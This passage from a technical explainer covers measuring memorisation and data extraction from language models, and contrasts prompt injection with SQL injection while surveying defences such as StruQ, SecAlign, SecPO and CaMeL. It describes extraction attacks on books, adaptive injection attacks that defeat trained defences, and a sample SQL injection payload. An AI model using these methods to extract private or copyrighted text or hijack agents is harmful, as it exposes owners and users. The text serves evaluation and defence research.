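The number of passages tested matters too. At one false match in 70,000, a test of a million passages would still produce about 14.

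The length of a match is only a rough guide to how hard the text was to predict. Fifty tokens of a standard licence may be easy to guess, while a random 20-character password would be convincing evidence of a leak even though it is much shorter. A tester who accepts shorter matches should therefore show that the text was hard to guess, or measure how often the same test produces false matches.

### Searching a reference corpus

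Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they search other collections of text for the model's output. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how earlier researchers used the public internet as a stand-in, checking passages by hand with Google. Nasr and colleagues automated the search in their tests of open models and ChatGPT, using a 9-terabyte collection of public text called AuxDataset.

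To search that much text quickly, they used a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. For nine trillion positions, this takes about 43 steps.

A long match shows that the model did not invent the passage, provided the collection is older than the model. Many recent web pages contain text written by chatbots, so a model's output could match a page that the same model wrote. A match also doesn't show which copy of the text the model learned from. A novel's opening chapter could have come from the book itself, a review or a fan site.

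If the search finds nothing, the passage may still come from licensed or private text, which only the developer or the text's owner can check. The search may also be too strict. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* searched two collections of web text for its longest extracted passages. Exact matching failed to find about 90% of those over 150 words, but when capitalization and punctuation were ignored, only about 13% were not found.

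### Negative controls

A negative control directly measures false leaks by running the same test on text the model can't have seen, usually because it was published after the model's training ended. Any "leak" from this text is a false positive.

Cooper and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the exact next 10 or 50 tokens.

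| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate estimated from controls | False-positive rate as a share of the apparent leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

Without the controls, a tester using ten-token matches would have reported ten times as much memorisation as one using 50-token matches, and about a quarter of what the ten-token tester reported could have been guesswork. Even the 5% in the last row is probably too high, because it comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain text the model had seen in training.

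If the tester can see probabilities, controls can also set the threshold for calling a passage memorised. The tester scores each passage by the probability that the model produces it, then compares a suspected leak $s$ with $N$ controls:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If four of 999 controls score as high as the suspected passage, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the tester decided beforehand to accept a false-positive rate of 1%, the passage counts as memorised. With 99 controls, the result cannot be lower than 1%, so a stricter standard requires more controls. The 1% rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 passages that the model never memorised should expect about 100 false positives.

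With this method and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues estimated that OLMo had memorised 2.64% of the training passages when tested with 50-token continuations, but only 1.06% with ten-token ones. The longer test produced fewer exact matches but detected more real memorisation, because so few controls scored high.

All of this depends on good controls, and even a new book may quote an old one. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for *The Hunger Games*, by the same author, but had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" because the model had probably memorised them. Leaving them in would have raised the threshold and hidden some real memorisation, but it would not have produced false positives.

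A control that is too hard to predict causes the more serious error. An article from 2024 may discuss people and events that were not in the model's training data. The model will then predict it badly for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and ordinary guesses about older articles will look like leaks by comparison. Choosing a control by the same author or from the same series reduces this problem but isn't always possible. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, there can be no new work by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and say so.

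Controls also have to go through every stage of the test. The control novel that Ahmed and colleagues used on commercial chatbots failed the opening probe on all four models, so the team never ran the long extraction on it. This is reassuring about the probe but doesn't test the scoring of long output. Four failures are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a probe with a 50% rate would still produce four failures out of four about 6% of the time. The study guards against false leaks mainly by requiring much longer matches.

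### Scoring a long recitation

A model that recites a chapter will usually get a few words wrong, so an exact comparison of the whole chapter would fail. Counting every shared phrase would make the opposite mistake. Ahmed and colleagues' measure, near-verbatim recall, allows small errors but counts only long passages:

1. **Match.** A program finds the longest run of words that appears in both the book and the model's output. It then searches the text before and after that run in the same way, which gives a series of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
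2. **Merge.** It joins blocks separated by no more than two words and drops any block that is still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks if no more than ten words separate them. The gaps must also be of nearly the same length in both texts.
3. **Drop short blocks.** It discards every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. **Score.** It adds up the matching words that remain and divides by the length of the book.

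Suppose a text has 1,000 words, and the output contains three widely separated matching blocks of 300, 150 and 40 words. The 40-word block is long enough to pass the first cut but not the second, so the score is

$$\frac{300 + 150}{1000} = 45\%$$

If the 40-word and 150-word blocks were only six words apart in both texts, the program would merge them into one block of 190 matching words. The score would then be 49%, because the six words in between don't count.

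The measure tends to undercount memorised text. Three 60-word blocks with 15 words between them would score zero, although the model probably did memorise them. The program may also miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these omissions to avoid counting coincidences, which is sensible because they don't know exactly what the models were trained on.

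### The dispute over five-word matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* uses a much looser measure, and its results have caused the field's main methodological dispute of 2026. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. The team split each book into excerpts of 300–500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. They fine-tuned the models to turn such summaries back into full text, training on either other books by the same author or books by someone else, such as Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of a book left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 outputs for each summary.

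A word in the book counted as "covered" if it was part of a run of at least five words that also appeared in any output. By this measure, fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper argued in September 2026 that this figure is invalid, partly because five words are too few to rule out coincidence. Any competent writer could produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table", and the models had many chances to do so. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times the text of the book. If one output contains a matching phrase, every occurrence of that phrase in the book counts as covered. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

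Cooper also objects that the summaries may reveal the text. In an invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo who decides with his companion Sam to go down to the marsh. A model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorised any of it. The team removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch matches where the model has rearranged the prompt's words.

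Running the procedure on books published after the models' training could show how much these problems matter, but the team did not run this negative control. It did fine-tune models on synthetic stories and described the resulting extraction as near zero. Yet GPT-4o covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* after that fine-tuning, compared with 6.3% before it. Cooper points out that the same level of coverage can't be treated as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

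Cooper's last complaint is that the study omitted its costs. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. The fragments are also scattered, and someone would need the book to put them in order. Both points matter to the claim that the output could replace the books in the market.

#### What the November version adds

The version of the paper dated November 6, 2026 adds new controls. On average, five-word matches covered 0.9% of a book when it was compared with an unrelated book, and 11.1% when it was compared with outputs for an unrelated book. When a book was compared with outputs for the same book, the averages were 35.2% for models fine-tuned on the same author and 48.5% for models fine-tuned on a different author, so common phrases can't explain most of the coverage.

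But these controls leave out the effect of the summaries. The outputs in the 11.1% control came from summaries of a different book, which did not contain the names and events of the book being scored. With the right summaries, the floor could be considerably higher. The results after fine-tuning on synthetic stories suggest this, since coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was between 19.4% and 28.2% on the three models. (Some of that was probably real memorisation, because Gemini and DeepSeek also reproduced passages of 64 and 90 words.)

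The team also checked whether summaries that shared more words with their excerpts led to longer matches. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, they found almost no correlation. This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long matches, but Cooper never suggested that they did. The check used only the longest match for each excerpt, so it doesn't address the objection about short matches. On average, a summary contained 57% of the proper nouns in its excerpt, which gave the models plenty of material for short matches.

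The most useful addition is a breakdown of coverage by run length. For models fine-tuned on a different author, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. If we apply the 5.6% share to the average coverage of 48.5%, these long runs covered about 2.7% of a typical book. Books varied widely, though, and long runs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

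| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models recite long passages from books left out of the fine-tuning | Well supported, with single passages of more than 460 words; Cooper accepts this |
| Fine-tuning on one author's books can bring out text by others | Well supported for the long passages |
| Models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book | Not established, because most of the coverage comes from short matches without a suitable control |
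| The output could replace the book | Not supported by scattered fragments; more plausible for a book such as *Coraline*, though the prompts still require a copy of it |

The team does not seem to have published a separate reply to Cooper. The abstract of the November version and the ICML 2026 conference listing for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* still give the 85–90% figure and describe extraction after synthetic fine-tuning as near zero. Cooper is not neutral, having co-written competing studies with their own measures of how much of a book a model has memorised. But the team's own breakdown supports the main objection, that the headline figure consists mostly of short matches.

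Some of those short matches are probably fragments of memorised text. To find out how many, the team could run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on several novels published after the models were trained. By Cooper's estimate, this would cost about $140 per book for GPT-4o, plus the cost of fine-tuning.

### Membership inference

A model may have trained on a text that it can't recite. Membership inference is an attempt to detect this from the probabilities the model assigns to the text. The simplest score is the pretraining loss averaged over the text's tokens, written $\ell_M(x)$ for model $M$ and text $x$. A low loss is weak evidence that the model trained on the text, because a standard licence has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy, and an oddly worded memo may have a high loss even if it was in the training data.

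A tester can partly correct for this by subtracting the loss from that of a reference model that did not train on the text:

$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell_M(x)$$

If both models have a loss of 0.5 on the licence, its score is 0. If the reference model has a loss of 3.4 on the memo and the tested model has 3.0, the memo's score is the difference, 0.4. The memo is therefore the better candidate for a leak, although the tested model has a higher loss on it than on the licence.

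Membership inference attacks have worked poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most did little better than guessing. Training on a text once among hundreds of billions of tokens may hardly change a model's predictions for it, and a supposedly unseen text often shares many phrases with the training data. Some earlier successes were also misleading because the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it, so the attack could succeed by telling old text from new. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a stronger attack by training many comparison models with and without particular texts. It did better than guessing, but its success was still limited, and an outside tester could seldom afford to train so many models.

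#### Why the false-positive rate matters so much

An attack's average accuracy is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular result. Researchers therefore set a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the share of training texts that the attack detects at that rate. Even at a low rate, most of the texts the attack flags can be false positives if few of the texts tested were in the training data.

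Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack detects 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 10 real members and 99 other articles, so the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 99} \approx 9\%$$

The same attack looks much better in a typical experiment, where half of the texts are members. With 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, it would flag 500 members and 50 non-members, so 91% of the flags would be correct. To match that on the publisher's articles, the attack would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

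Newer work uses extraction to test membership. A model can memorise only text it was trained on, so when a passage clears the threshold set by Cooper and colleagues' controls, this is also evidence that it was in the training data. However, the test finds only members that the model has memorised. In the Wikipedia experiment, it would detect fewer than 3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, it would correctly flag about three of the publisher's 10,000 articles and falsely flag about ten. A publisher would need a stricter threshold, or other evidence that the developer had collected the articles.

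### What a failed attack leaves open

A long, distinctive match proves a leak if the text was not in the model's context and comparable unseen text almost never produces such a match. A failed attack does not prove that there is no leak. The model may have refused, the tester may have used the wrong prefix, or the passage may be too improbable to appear in the number of attempts made. Cooper and colleagues measured how much memorised text testers can miss for this last reason in Llama 3.1 70B. They compared each of several books with a later one by the same author and counted a passage as memorised if it was more probable than anything in the later book, after removing quotations from older works. The thresholds were extremely low, between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. For *The Hunger Games* the share was 53.3%, and for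 Coates's book it was 31.3%, but in *Killer Instinct* only one passage counted as memorised.

Most of this text would never appear in practice. A tester would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, a tester could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if near matches counted.

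Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorised" only if it clears the threshold and a tester can obtain it with a realistic number of attempts. The 12.3% figure is useful to a developer who wants to know what users could extract. The 68.5% figure is more relevant to a dispute about what the weights contain, but a tester who sees only the model's replies can't measure it.

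When an attack fails to recover a private letter, testers can make the failure more informative by running the same attack on text that the model has already recited. If the attack can't recover that text either, its failure on the letter is very weak evidence that the model didn't memorise it. If it recovers *Harry Potter* but nothing from the letter, the attack does work on this model. The model could still have memorised the letter less strongly than a famous novel, and a longer prefix or a better attack might recover it.

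## How these attacks differ from SQL injection and other conventional injection

Testers of conventional software rarely face as much doubt as testers of language models. Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a flaw that can often be proven with two requests and fixed by changing one line of code. Security researchers disagree about whether prompt injection can ever have a fix that simple.

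### A query that changes its structure

SQL is the language in which programs ask databases for records. Suppose a library's website lets readers type their name to see their loans. The program builds its query by joining the reader's input to fixed text:

```
"SELECT title FROM loans WHERE reader = '" + input + "'"
```

A reader who types `susan` produces a harmless query:

```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE reader = 'susan'
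```

An attacker who types `' OR '1'='1` produces a different one:

```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE reader = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the input closes the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition 1=1 is true for every row in the table, so the attacker receives everybody's loans.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends `SELECT title FROM loans WHERE reader = ?` and supplies the input separately. The database works out the structure of the query first and only then puts the input in the marked place, as a value. Given the attacker's text, it searches for a reader whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. No input can alter the structure, so the developer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type. (A parameter can stand only for a value. If readers may choose which column to sort by, the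 program has to check their choice against a fixed list.)

Cross-site scripting is the same fault in a web page. Someone posts a comment that contains code, and other visitors' browsers run it. In command injection, text that should have been a file name ends one operating-system command and starts another. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the fault to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from Cap'n Crunch cereal produced that tone, and people used it to make free calls until the phone system moved its signals to a separate channel.

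Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare several of these cases in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and conclude that separating commands from data solved them, whereas getting better at recognising malicious input did not. Prompt injection is the only entry in their table without a known fix.

### The confusable deputy

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a warning against the comparison with SQL. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix that may never come. (The NCSC doesn't disclose most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.)

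David C argues that a parameterised query can enforce a boundary between commands and values because the database engine handles them differently. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from everything in its context. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, mark the untrusted parts or scan for attacks, but in David C's view all these measures try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make.

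David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person it serves and can't determine whose authority to use. The programmer Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it saved its output, and one of them named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote it.

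An email assistant that obeys a stranger's message makes the same mistake with its owner's permissions. The remedy for Hardy's compiler was to open any file a user named with that user's permissions. This could work because the compiler received the file name separately and knew who had supplied it. A language model can't reliably trace a request to its author, which is why David C calls it inherently confusable and advises developers to limit the damage instead. One suggested rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do anyway, which is usually very little. The Record notes that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

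David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites. That may be optimistic, since it ranks second on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses across all kinds of software. Developers have a fix for SQL injection, though they still forget to use it.

### What changes for a tester

| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A program joins input to a query, and the database parses both as a command | An application puts instructions and outside text in one context, and the model has only learned which to follow |
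| Repeatability | The same input on the same data gives the same result | The same input can work on one run and fail on the next |
| Proof | Two requests that differ only in an added condition, or the faulty line of code | A success rate over many runs, compared with runs without the planted text |
| Fix | A parameterised query | Training and filters lower the rate; limits on tools reduce the damage |
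| Retest | Can close the finding | Can close it only if something outside the model makes the harm impossible |

A tester can prove SQL injection by adding a condition that is always true, then one that is always false, and checking whether the page changes. A reviewer with the source code may not need to run the program, because a line that joins user input to a query is the bug. Finding a similar line in an application built on a language model doesn't help, because every such application joins outside text to its instructions.

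The biggest difference is in the retest. A parameterised query removes the flaw for every input, so the tester can read the new code, repeat the attack and close the finding. Other queries in the program may still join strings, including some that use text an attacker stored earlier. After a developer retrains a model, a retest covers only the attacks the tester tries. Only 2% of one benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% with a search that adapted to the model.

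The wording of a finding affects whether a retest can close it. No retest can close "the model follows instructions in emails". But if the finding is "an email can make the assistant send files to an outside address", the developer can remove the assistant's ability to contact outside addresses, and the tester can confirm that the permission is gone.

### Stolen records and recovered traces

An attacker who uses SQL injection gets records exactly as the database stores them, and can count a table's rows to check that none are missing. Afterwards, the owner may be able to tell from the logs which records the attacker took, and can correct the query, tighten permissions and delete unneeded records.

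Someone who extracts text from a model gets whatever the model memorised, sometimes with a word changed, and perhaps on only one attempt in a thousand. The extracted text doesn't show how much more the model memorised. The developer can't delete the memorised text as they could delete a database row, and deleting the original document doesn't change the weights. There is also no access rule to repair, because every user of a model draws on the same weights, whereas a database can let a clerk see loans but not payments.

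If a chatbot can query a database, a prompt injection may steal rows from it. This resembles SQL injection because the stolen records are exact, the database can log the query, and narrower permissions would have prevented the loss. If a tester reports that "the chatbot leaked customer data" without establishing whether the data came from the model's context or its weights, the developer cannot choose a remedy.

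Model inversion resembles reconstruction attacks on statistical databases more than it resembles SQL injection. These databases answer questions about groups but don't show individual records. If a hospital reports that two of Ann, Ben and Carl have a disease, and that one of Ann and Ben has it, then Carl has it. Adding a small random error to each answer prevents this subtraction, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors don't protect the database against someone who asks enough questions.

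One version of their proof is short. Let $x$ be the secret list, with a 1 for each person who has the disease and a 0 for everyone else. For any group, the database gives the number of 1s with an error of at most $E$. The attacker collects the answers for all possible groups and finds any list $x'$ that fits every answer to within $E$. Now take the group $S$ of people marked 1 in $x$ but 0 in $x'$. The true count for this group is $|S|$, and the count according to $x'$ is 0. Both are within $E$ of the same answer, so

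$$|S| \le 2E$$

The same holds for people marked 0 in $x$ but 1 in $x'$, so the attacker's list is wrong about at most $4E$ people. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 50, at least 9,800 entries are correct.

Dinur and Nissim also showed that roughly $n \log^2 n$ random questions about $n$ people recover nearly the whole list if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. That is a practical number of questions, whereas nobody could ask about every possible group of 10,000 people. Differential privacy grew out of this line of work, which is why it adds noise and tracks how much all the answers together reveal.

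Inversion works in a similar way. The warfarin attack and gradient inversion both look for hidden values that would explain the numbers an attacker can see. This is usually harder than attacking a statistical database, where every answer is close to a true count of the records. A language model's probabilities depend far less directly on its training records, with no known limit on the error. Word-for-word extraction is less similar, because the secret appears in the reply and the attacker doesn't have to solve for it.

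### Training a model to respect a boundary

Several teams have tried to build the boundary that David C considers missing. StruQ gives a model the prompt and the data in separate sections. Ordinary software marks the sections with reserved tokens and removes anything resembling those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge a marker. The team also trained the model to ignore extra instructions in the data section, using examples that contained them.

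With StruQ, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no measured loss of usefulness. On a Llama model, the success rate of attacks written and refined by another language model fell from 97% to 9%. For attacks that used the model's gradients, it fell only from 97% to 58%. In later tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, an attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded in every case. StruQ's markers are as hard to forge as the structure of a parameterised query, but the model is only trained to follow them, whereas a parser must follow the query's structure.

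A successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that answers the user's request over the one that follows the planted instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested this defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking and travel tasks for agents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of the tasks without the defence and 6.2% with it. The planted instruction always came at the end of the training examples, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that was often the user's real request, and the model returned nothing.

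Putting about half the planted instructions at the start of the data largely fixed this. With that change and better example replies, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than the undefended model, though the team could not fully explain why. Its attack rate did not stay low under adaptive attacks, and the team acknowledges that prompt injection "is not solved".

The best result so far comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published in October. They changed two things. Their program made 240 attempts to find a strong attack for each training example, where Meta-SecAlign had used fixed ones. They also changed what the model has to improve on. For each example, divide the probability of the reply to the user by the probability of the reply to the attacker, and take the logarithm. Let $A$ be the result for the model in training, which sees the planted instruction,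 and $B$ the result for the original, undefended model. Both methods minimise

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta (A - B)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the trained model favours the user's reply more strongly than the original does. In Meta-SecAlign, the original model also sees the planted instruction and tends to follow it, so the trained model gets credit for beating a poor standard. In SecPO, the original sees the clean document and strongly favours the user's reply, which is a much harder standard to match.

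SecPO's team tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80 AgentDojo tasks and allowed 800 attack attempts at each. Attacks succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks with SecPO, compared with 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% with no defence. The model's usefulness hardly changed on nine benchmarks. The improvement is large, although seven successes in 80 tasks are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 17%. The successful attacks came from a kind of search not used in training, which makes simple overfitting less likely. But the team ran the tests itself and used no human attackers, who broke every defence they tried in *The Attacker Moves Second*. On another benchmark, 12.3% of attacks succeeded when the planted instruction resembled the user's own task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis in a diagnosis task, even though the attacks were not adapted to the model.

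#### Ranking the sources

An instruction hierarchy has more levels than a split between prompt and data. OpenAI's version ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with all the higher-ranking ones. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse, but it can still follow the user's request to answer in French.

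In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on such conflicts, while an attacking model wrote new ones throughout. They kept the tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, so GPT-5 Mini could not earn rewards by fooling a judge. Average resistance over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and resistance to human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The remaining failure rate of about 12% against skilled attackers would be unacceptable for a parameterised query. The trained model was also slightly worse as a chatbot, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

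#### Safe because the text is gone

A parameterised query also preserves the data, so the library's database can store a reader's name that looks like a command and return it unchanged. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defended models can do the same. In one example, a model has to list the universities in a document that contains the planted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California". One that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that skips it leaves Stanford out. Ordinary attack tests would count the last two as equally safe.

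Across 1,168 such examples and 48 combinations of model, settings and defence, no combination did well at both resisting injections and keeping the planted text as data. An undefended Llama model kept the text in 96.5% of cases but resisted only 47.8% of the injections. SecAlign versions of two Llama models resisted 99.3% but kept the text in only 71.0% and 73.9% of cases. Dropping a suspicious sentence may be harmless in a summary, but a translator that silently drops sentences from a contract is broken, and attack success rate doesn't measure that failure.

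Meta-SecAlign reports a more encouraging result for a model asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out. After training, the model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. This kind of training can teach a model to handle commands as text, but about a fifth of the answers were still wrong.

#### A proof, and what it assumes

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no training can make the boundary perfect. Suppose an ideal observer looks at a model's internal numbers for a piece of text and guesses whether the text was trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

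$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when trusted and untrusted text produce the same range of numbers equally often, to 1, when the two never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because the word "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in an attacker's email. For the later layers, where the model combines each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

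The assumption is plausible, given how easily probes misclassified tool output as user text. But the formula doesn't give the size of the error. With a TV of 0.98, the error would be 1%, and training might reduce it further. The proof therefore supports David C's view that a model offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained one will fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, to be solved "if attainable".

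### Putting the boundary outside the model

The proof doesn't cover systems in which ordinary software decides what the model may do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to varying degrees.

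| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content that those calls handle |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make its own document give the wrong answer |
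| Dual model | A model with tools never reads untrusted text; a model without tools reads it and stores the results under labels | Put false information in the stored results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the removal |

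CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google and ETH Zurich, writes code before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The main model sees only this request and writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model, which has no tools, tidy the text, and sends the result to the boss's address. A planted instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. CaMeL also tags each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call.

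This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, because the structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives. But this protects only the actions. The attacker can still change the schedule that the boss receives, and the boss may act on it.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that such designs lose up to 30% of task completion on the same benchmark. They consider this comparison unfair because an undefended agent scores well only if it is allowed to take risky actions that a real product would ask a person to approve.

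The agent Prudentia takes the security rules into account when it plans. If a user wants it to work through ten tasks listed in an email, it can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving each task. Without any human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than an earlier system with the same kind of guarantee. If the user does vouch for an email, the guarantee depends on their judgement, and vouching for a malicious email removes the protection against it. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and these systems label whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from an attacker's web page.

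Most of the evidence for these designs comes from fixed attacks, and the failed defences also scored well against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues therefore retested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one hand-written attack on a small, weak model. A fixed rule should be harder to manipulate than a model, but an attacker can still look for a harmful action that the rule permits.

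Almost none of these defences protect training data, because they are designed for an honest user and a malicious document. In an extraction test, the user is the attacker and the text is already in the weights. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop a model from reciting a novel to someone who asked for it. An action selector would prevent this, because its users never see text the model wrote.
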